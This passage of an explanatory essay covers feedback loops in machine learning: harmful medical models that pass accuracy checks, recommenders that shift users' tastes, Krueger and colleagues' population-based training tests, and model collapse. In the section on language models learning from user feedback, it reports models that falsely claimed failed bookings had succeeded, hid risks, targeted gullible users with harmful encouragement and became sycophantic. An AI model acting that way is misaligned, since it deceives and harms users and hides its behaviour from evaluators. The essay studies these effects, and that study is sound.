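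If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthma patients home and taken away the care that made them low-risk. The prediction would then have become false, and patients would have died. The researchers saw the danger in time and decided not to use neural networks on patients, even though they were the most accurate models in the project, because the networks had surely learned the asthma rule too and might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

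Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still read, using data on 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. All three patterns help predict deaths in the records, so the researchers relied on their knowledge of medicine to notice the problem.

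If the hospital had used the asthma rule, deaths among patients rated low-risk would have exposed the error. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients and still pass a common accuracy check after deployment. In their main example, a medical center wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it treats only those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to it.

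Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and radiotherapy raises their chance of surviving six months from 30 to 50 percent but does nothing for the other patients. The center used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 55 percent. The accuracy measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

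| | Survival, slow-growing tumors | Survival, fast-growing tumors | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Model decides | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.65 |

The model causes one patient in ten to die, yet its AUC rises. The theorem covers simple cases like this one, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harm can occur without extreme treatment effects.

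Another check, *calibration*, compares predicted rates with actual ones. The model would fail this check here, because it predicts 50 percent survival for patients who now survive 30 percent of the time. But a model that saved lives would also become miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it does not change outcomes. A beneficial model's AUC can also fall, for example if the model directs an effective treatment to previously untreated high-risk patients and their outcomes become more like everyone else's.

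Retraining the model would turn off the alarm without helping any patients. The new model would correctly predict 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumors, and the center would go on withholding radiotherapy. The next round of data would then confirm the prediction, making the harmful model performatively stable. Its average squared error would also be lower than that of correct forecasts under the old policy (0.225 compared with 0.245), because individual outcomes are easier to predict when 30 percent of patients survive than when 50 percent do.

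Hospital records may also no longer show whether a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If the technology improves, some of these patients could benefit, but the hospital would have no new data on how they do with it.

### People who learn what a model measures

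Loan applicants may try to improve their credit scores through *strategic adaptation*, which means changing a feature that a model measures without changing what that feature used to indicate. For example, an applicant might close unused credit lines to get a better score but be no more likely to repay. Paying off debts instead might lower their risk of default.

In the simulation that Perdomo and colleagues ran, each applicant weighs a better score against the cost of changing a feature, which leads to

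new value = old value − ε × θ

where θ is the feature's weight in the predicted risk of default and ε is larger when change is cheaper. If θ is 2 and ε is 0.5, every applicant lowers the feature by 1 and defaults as often as before. A lender who knew this could simply add the 1 back. The feature loses information when some people can change it more easily than others, because it then partly measures who knows how to work the system.

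A lender can also anticipate how borrowers will respond to its rule and choose the rule that works best after they respond, called the performatively optimal model. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) tested this idea in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Decision rules that accounted for how hard each behavior was to manipulate classified people more accurately than standard algorithms did. Such rules depend on good estimates of that difficulty, which a new technology can change suddenly.

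Generative AI had this effect on job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts and send a written proposal with each bid. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

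The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. They gave no credit for customization if the worker had nearly copied the text from another application. They measured effort as the time between a worker first viewing the job and applying. They then estimated how the score affected the chance of being hired, compared with a lower bid.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
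|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among hired workers | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on an application wrote better-fitting proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024, effort predicted good work almost as strongly as before. But employers can't observe effort directly, and they could no longer infer it from the proposals. Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.88 on average, and those that took more time tended to score lower.

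Other things changed over the same period, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. AI is still the most likely explanation for the higher scores, because the same workers' scores jumped just when the site introduced its tool.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information, by fitting an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and simulating the market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These simulated changes probably overstate the effect so far, because employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also studies Freelancer, shows that cover letters lost information but finds no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The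 two studies differ on wages, which fell by 5 percent in the simulation. Their hiring results are compatible, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with less able workers.

Scientific writing shows a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more complex writing went with greater scientific merit in manuscripts written without AI, but with lower peer assessments in manuscripts written with AI's help. An editor or screening model that learned from the older papers would now favor some weaker manuscripts.

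### An experiment with sleep reminders

A field experiment on a short-video platform tracked how a change in what people saw changed the system's later behavior. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users spent 14.75 percent more time on the platform late at night than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. The increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

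According to Luo and colleagues, this happened because the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed these users more of the same kind of content. Because the platform assigned users at random, the increase in use is well established. The explanation is less certain, since the campaign might also have given people a lasting taste for celebrity videos. But the platform's logs show that the mix of videos in users' feeds changed afterwards, as the explanation predicts.

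## Learning systems that gain by changing their own data

The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied raised viewing time by accident. A learning system might produce such effects regularly if its developers keep whichever version scores best, and some versions score well because of how they change users. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks on news stories becomes more accurate as it learns what readers like, which is what its designers wanted. But as Krueger and colleagues point out, its accuracy score also improves if unpredictable readers leave, or if everyone comes to like the same few topics.

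Any widely used system causes some auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), even if its training doesn't favor behaviors because of the shift they cause. For example, a recommender that bores some readers will lose them, but it won't learn to drive them away unless its training responds to the gain in accuracy from their leaving.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

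If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, a learning system has an incentive to drive away the harder ones. That incentive can stay hidden from the system if each training step uses only the current click, because a reader's departure affects only later clicks. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not act on it, for example because it is too hard to work out which stories drive people away. Good behavior in a complicated setting is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. The researchers built two tests simple enough that they could expect a system to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

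Hiding an incentive also doesn't forbid the behavior. A recommender with no incentive to change people's minds may still change them by showing people a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent that.

### A costly guess that makes the next step easier

In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers at each step without any input. Both numbers come from normal distributions with a mean of 0:

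y₁ ~ N(0, s × σ²)

y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

The second entry in each bracket is the variance. The state s is either 0 or 1, and the learner can't observe it. When s is 0, y₁ is always 0. The learner's guess for y₂ determines the next state, which is 0 if the guess is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

The loss is the squared error, so the best guess at any single step is 0 for both numbers. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has an average total loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ raises its average loss on y₂ from 1 to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but it has no loss on y₁, so its total is also about 1.25. Each high guess increases the expected loss at the current step and reduces the loss only at the next step.

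Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the guesses to reduce the current loss, which pulls them towards 0. Learners that used it alone almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* (PBT), a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every T steps it does the following:

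1. Score each learner on the latest step.
2. Replace the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including everything those have learned.
3. Randomly adjust the settings of all the learners.

With large populations and a small T, learners often failed the test. If a learner's guess for y₂ happens to rise above 0.5, its y₁ is 0 at the next step. Its loss then tends to be lower than the others', which makes PBT more likely to copy it. The loss function is unchanged, and gradient descent still reduces only the current loss, but PBT ranks the learners by losses that depend on their earlier guesses. A larger population is more likely to include a learner with a high guess, and a smaller T gives PBT more chances to copy it.

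### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more now, whatever it did last time. But cooperating raises the next reward by one point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2.

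Krueger and colleagues set γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0. An agent this short-sighted should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. This counts as a failure even though cooperating earns more, because developers might make a system short-sighted precisely so that it has no reason to change its surroundings for later benefit. Cooperation in the test represents any such change.

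Agents trained by a standard method without PBT almost always defected. With PBT they often learned to cooperate, even when T was 1 and PBT compared rewards from a single step. The following example, which extends one from Krueger and colleagues, shows how this can happen. Five agents have all been cooperating when agent 1 switches to defecting.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What PBT does next |
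|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 1 onto agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 2 onto agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto agent 2 |

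By step 6, all five agents are cooperating again. An agent gains by defecting only if it has just cooperated. One that keeps defecting soon earns less than those that keep cooperating, and PBT replaces it.

PBT could therefore favor cooperation either because it selects agents over a longer period or because agents that cooperate now have usually cooperated before. Krueger and colleagues tested these explanations separately. First they replaced PBT with an outer learning process that maximized the total reward over T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so a longer period is enough to reveal the incentive. To test the second explanation alone, they used Q-learning with no outer process.

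### When a habit makes the worse action look better

When γ is 0, this version of Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the average reward that followed it. The agent can't observe its previous move. If it had cooperated and defected equally often before each of the two actions, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would correctly defect.

But the agent tends to repeat itself. It chooses the action with the higher estimate 90 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise, so it takes the other action on about 5 percent of steps. During a long spell of defecting, the average rewards are

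defecting: 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45

cooperating: 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0 = −0.95

During a long spell of cooperating, defecting earns an average of 0.45 and cooperating earns −0.05. Defecting is also better by half a point during a long spell of defecting. However, most of the agent's experience of defecting comes from spells of defecting, where it earns an average of −0.45, and most of its experience of cooperating comes from spells of cooperating, where it earns −0.05. When the agent combines all its experience into one average per action, the advantage of defecting can disappear.

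In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, and its two estimates stayed almost equal. A random defection after cooperation earns half a point and raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher of the two, the agent starts to defect regularly, but each defection after the first loses half a point, so the estimate soon falls and the agent returns to cooperating.

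The agent uses P(reward | action) in place of P(reward | do(action)), the same error a model makes when it ranks treatments by their recorded recovery rates. The confounder is the agent's own habit, which influences both its current action and, through its previous action, the current state. On-policy data can't remove this confounder, because the agent gathered all of the data itself. If the agent could observe its previous move, it could compare the two actions within each row of the reward table and would find that defecting yields a higher immediate reward.

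The failure depended on how training began. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous move to cooperation. From that start, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and they kept doing so in runs of 50,000 steps. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted agent can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

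### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If an agent cooperates, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit. In population-based training (PBT), that next agent is a competitor. In Q-learning, swapping breaks the link between an agent's usual actions and the state it encounters.

Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without PBT, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. Swapping was less reliable with ten agents and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

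It did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives and the recommender puts the article it predicts they will click at the top. The reader's type then becomes more or less common on the site, depending on how much they like that article. Readers of that type also become slightly more interested in the article's topic.

The readership usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Once accuracy passed 60 percent, recommenders with PBT caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it. Below that level they caused less, perhaps because only fairly good predictors can benefit from the drift.

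Context swapping had no clear effect on the drift under PBT, and it slowed learning when the researchers didn't use PBT. The copies of the site become less alike as their readers change, so the best prediction in one copy may be wrong in the next. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be hard to ensure on a platform where users interact.

This simulation had the drift built in, and its results held only when the mix of readers changed faster than the readers' interests. It shows that a new training procedure can increase the drift even if the performance measure stays the same. It can't show how far real readers would change, or whether a real recommender would learn to raise its score this way when there are many others.

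### Recommenders that change what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences depend partly on what they expect to see. The simulation represents each user's taste as an angle on a circle, and users tend to adopt tastes that the recommender will satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random near certain angles, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users toward those angles.

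A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement shifted users' tastes into a narrow range. Hiding the long-term incentive by using a short-sighted recommender weakened this shift but did not prevent it.

To judge such shifts, Carroll and colleagues asked how well the items users chose would have suited them if the recommender hadn't changed their tastes. They compared the items with users' original tastes and with the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained another recommender to do well on both comparisons and on engagement.

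| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, also trained on the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would not have appealed to them at the start. The revised version avoided this but had about 30 percent less engagement. It may also discourage changes that users would welcome, such as a new taste for opera.

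A platform would want these figures before deploying a recommender, so it would have to predict how users would respond to recommendations that nobody has yet made. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on the recorded choices of people who had used a mixture of other recommenders. The model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the harmful one was too optimistic, with a total of 8.91 on the three measures when the true total was 6.33. Real records would be harder to learn from, because the researchers assumed they knew how tastes determine choices.

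*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that the evidence on recommenders is hard to combine because simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions, while studies of real users tend to be short and subject to platforms' policies. In one of the longer experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

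Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. People kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the study had 4,965 participants and that earlier studies, which switched an algorithm off, couldn't tell whether it had already shaped people's views.

Shorter exposure may have much less effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. But according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments provide little evidence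 about the effects of years of use.

The X experiment is good evidence that a recommender can cause a lasting shift in its users, but it doesn't show that training favored the algorithm because of that shift. To find out, researchers would need to compare recommenders whose training responded to later changes in users with recommenders whose training didn't, as Krueger and colleagues did in simulation.

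### Language models that learn from users' reactions

A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings can also raise its score by influencing the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers alternated between collecting ratings and training the model on them.

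In one setting, the model tried to book flights with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would have a good experience and give higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

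The second setting is the clearer example of ADS, because the advice changed what users did and therefore how they rated later replies. The false booking claims exploited something users couldn't observe. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about good experiences is unrealistic.

Training also led the model to treat vulnerable users differently. In a therapy-like setting, only 2 percent of users rated encouragement of harmful habits highly, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

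Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model being trained began to talk users out of booking.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used it to score ten earlier chatbots, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts. The chatbots' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried them.

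The researchers then used the predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave it a different weight in each of three chatbots.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies that contain "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the predictor's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so a goodbye is partly a sign that the conversation has already gone well. When training rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye, the most heavily optimized version sometimes did so repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

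Hearts still increased, perhaps mostly because the chatbot became more cheerful. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the goodbyes. It also covers only one round of the feedback loop, because Han and colleagues don't report retraining the predictor on reactions to the new chatbots. It shows that a correlation became a less reliable guide once a model acted on it, but not whether users themselves changed.

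OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

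### Models that learn from earlier models' output

A model can also change future training data without gaining anything from it. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a website where some people tag their photos by hand and others let a model do it. Developers then retrain the model on all the tags. Suppose the site has photos of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, and nothing in the images shows which is which.

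If 67 percent of a site's photos have the tag "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely tag will tag every new photo "nurse". Once it has tagged as many new photos as the site had before, the share with that tag will have risen to 83 percent. A model that chooses tags at random, in proportion to their frequency in the data, keeps the share at about 67 percent. But only 56 percent of its tags are right, compared with 67 percent for the first model.

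Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the bias of the model it produces differs from the bias of its training data by at most δ on average, whatever the data. Suppose that people tag m new photos between one retraining and the next, and the model tags k. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then however often developers retrain,

difference from the human bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

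A simple balance shows where this formula comes from. Suppose that the model always adds the full δ, and that the bias of the data has settled at b above the human level. The model's new tags then have an excess bias of b + δ and people's new tags have none, so

b = (b + δ) × k / (m + k)

which gives b = δ × k / m. The model's own excess is b + δ, which equals the bound. If people tag 1,000 photos for every 4,000 that the model tags, an error of 1 percentage point can grow to 5 points but no further.

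In experiments, feedback was stable for a simple image classifier, but it rapidly increased gender bias in a model that labeled people's roles in photos. Language models produced more toxic and repetitive text over successive rounds. These changes were much smaller when the models sampled their words than when they searched for the most probable text. The analysis assumes that the model affects only the tags and people keep posting the same kinds of photos.

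If people add nothing, m is 0 and the formula gives no limit. Even a model that reproduces frequencies correctly on average can then lose information. Suppose it learns from 1,000 sentences, one of which contains a rare word, and writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each later model learns only from the sentences the previous one wrote, no later model will use the word once it has disappeared. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent.

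This is a small case of *model collapse*, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models trained on more and more AI-generated data. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites examples from image, code and text models. In the rare-word example, developers could prevent the loss by keeping the original 1,000 sentences in every later dataset. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that adding synthetic data to the old data can have very different results from replacing the old data, although even adding it prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

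Fresh human data also helps, but researchers disagree about how much is necessary. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model remained stable when 90 percent of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more fresh data is needed than earlier work implied. But *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper whose title states that collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes, in the simple case of repeatedly estimating a normal distribution.

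Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model may still work well. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse even if it never gets worse from one generation to the next.

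## Whether more data and larger models solve the problem

Larger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes of most kinds, so one might expect them to outgrow the failures described so far. In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that they may not. Their argument concerns *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means fitting a model by minimizing its average loss on a fixed dataset. Behavior cloning works this way, and so does the first stage of training a language model, which learns to predict the next word of human text. The argument has three premises:

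1. ERM on fixed data teaches a model correlations that depend on causes it can't observe, because using them lowers its loss.
2. Developers then use the model to act, and not only to predict.
3. The model's actions create situations where those correlations fail.

If all three hold, more data of the same kind only teaches the model the same correlations more precisely.

### Shorts and ice cream

Suppose a model can observe whether people wear shorts and whether they buy ice cream, but not the weather. In the sun, 90 percent of people in shorts buy ice cream. Otherwise, 25 percent do. The model learns

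P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun | shorts)

In a sunny town, where 80 percent of people in shorts are out in the sun, the correct prediction for someone in shorts is 77 percent. In a cloudy town, where only 20 percent of people in shorts are in the sun, it is 38 percent. If three quarters of the training examples with shorts come from the sunny town, a model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) predicts 67 percent, which is wrong in both towns. Training on a thousand times as many examples in the same proportions would still give 67 percent. A model that was also given the town each example came from could learn both figures.

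Even the correct figures are a poor guide to action. Imagine that an ice cream seller in the sunny town gives everyone shorts to wear every day. The weights must now be the shares of all days, and not of the days when people choose shorts:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.9 × P(sun) + 0.25 × P(no sun)

If half the days are sunny and the sun is the only confounder, 57.5 percent of people given shorts would buy ice cream, not 77 percent. If shorts don't affect appetite, the same 57.5 percent would have bought it anyway. A seller who knows the town can correct the prediction but still doesn't know whether to give away shorts.

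The premise about ERM is hard to dispute when the data is missing something relevant, because the same records of human behavior can then fit opposite conclusions about what an action would do. The premise about use is also true, since language models already work as agents. People mostly disagree about whether broad training data fills in what is missing, and whether later training can correct for whatever is still missing.

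### Three replies

Human text contains a lot of explicit information about causes, from reports of experiments to plain facts like "the moon causes tides". A model has to learn some of this to predict the text. People also get most of their scientific knowledge from reading rather than from running their own trials. Supporters of the argument accepted that models would learn to imitate such text, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubted that the ability would be reliable, or that a model would use what it had read when nobody asked about causes. The experiments by Lin and colleagues provide some evidence for that doubt. Simulated people's fixed traits changed with the treatment a researcher assigned to them, even though language models can readily explain why assigning a treatment can't change someone's race.

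Another reply is that a large network can infer what it can't observe. If some people in shorts carry sunscreen and others carry umbrellas, the model can infer the weather. The supporters answered that a model can guess at hidden variables but can't confirm the guess without interventions or labels that show where each example came from. Gregor Mendel inferred that genes exist without seeing them, but he did so by intervening, through cross-breeding peas. How much inference helps depends on the input. Web pages contain many clues about who wrote them and why, while a hospital record may contain no sign of what a doctor noticed at the bedside.

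Developers can also keep training the model on the situations it encounters in use. If they do this with ERM, the supporters argued, the model may just learn the correlations in the new data, which can fail when conditions change again. Its actions could also change those situations faster than developers can retrain it. Letting the model learn from the results of its own actions is more promising. The supporters thought the most important open question was whether such training could affordably correct what a model had learned from fixed data.

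Further training may not have to correct much, because a model that has learned a misleading correlation may also have learned the causal relation. Each helps to predict some of the text. If so, further training only has to change which one the model uses when it acts. Developers now routinely follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning, so the original argument no longer describes the leading language models, though it still describes a model trained only to imitate a hospital's doctors.

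### Learning to experiment from a fixed record

A model can learn from a fixed record how to discover causes that the record doesn't contain. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built systems of five linked variables, A to E, and changed the links in every episode. A demonstrator set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a model to imitate the demonstrator in these episodes, but left out every system in which D influenced E.

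In the test systems, D had a strong influence on E. The clone ran the experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the demonstrator's much better than rules based on correlations did. To do this, it had to set the variables itself rather than only observe them.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which a hidden rule made either color, shape or texture decide which object earned the reward. The model could change objects to find out which property mattered. After four worked examples, it could solve games that depended on a property that had never mattered in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

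This is an exception to the idea that passive data can teach only correlations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper come from interventions whether a model runs the experiment or reads about it. But their demonstrator had to experiment because it didn't know the causal links in advance. The expert in the prize-or-frog game already knows where the prize is and never looks first, so cloning it would not teach a model to look first. Lampinen's clone also had unlimited data, and the systems were small and had no feedback loops.

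### What robust behavior requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. In their setup, the agent is told what has changed but can't retrain.

The proof finds the exact conditions under which the agent's decision switches. To see how this works, suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a customer in the sunny town will buy ice cream. Everyone wears free shorts, and the seller's freezer works on a share q of days, chosen at random. Nobody can buy ice cream when it is broken. The chance of a sale is therefore

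q × P(ice cream | do(shorts))

and the best prediction switches from "no" to "yes" when this passes 50 percent. An agent that switches at q = 0.87 must be using a probability of 0.5/0.87, or 57.5 percent, for the effect of giving out shorts. An agent that relied on the 77 percent from the records would switch at q = 0.65, which is too early. With enough questions of this kind, an outsider could reconstruct the whole causal diagram and its probabilities from the agent's decisions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the errors in the reconstruction grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

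The theorem gives some support to both sides. A model that kept succeeding under a wide range of interventions would have to contain causal knowledge, however it was trained. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal relations, the agent can't learn them, even if it has every incentive to.

The result also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, though the researchers expect they can extend it. The range of changes matters too. *General agents contain world models*, from 2025, proves that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment, so good performance on short tasks is weak evidence of a causal model.

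### Clones that play video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested directly how scale affects imitators. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D video games and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate them. The models received recent images and the player's recent key presses and mouse movements, so they could learn to simply repeat the last action, which is known as the copycat problem.

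The researchers began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network received three random numbers and two signals: whether there was an obstacle, and whether the brake light was on from the step before. Their measure was

log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

This measure is zero for a network that gives the two signals equal weight, and it rises without limit as the network learns to respond only to the obstacle. Deeper networks learned to ignore the other signal faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would have solved the task. All the other networks eventually found a nearly correct policy. Spencer and colleagues' account of causal confusion predicts this result, because the input contained everything the driver responded to.

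In a real game, nobody knows the true causes of each key press. The researchers therefore replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the clone's predictions changed. A clone that only repeated the last action would have a *causality score* of zero on this test. The score rose with model size and the amount of data, except when the data was limited to 30 million frames, or about 420 hours of play.

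This is good evidence that scale weakens the copycat problem, but not that the clones learned the correct causes, because the score counts any reliance on the images. A clone that braked whenever it saw its own dashboard light would also rely on the images and could score well. The score even kept rising after the clones had begun to overfit.

Better prediction didn't reliably lead to better play. In a simple shooting game, the four models scored 24, 21, 28 and 37, from smallest to largest. Their times around a hovercraft track showed no clear trend. In commercial games, the researchers compared videos without knowing which model had played and preferred the largest model's play. They also trained a 600-million-parameter model on about ten times as much extra video, labeled with actions that another model had guessed. This substantially lowered its prediction error, but the researchers didn't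 significantly prefer its play.

The fitted curve for the largest model also levels off as the data grows, with perplexity approaching 1.111, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, and some may come from reasons the players had that the recordings don't capture. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't remove either source.

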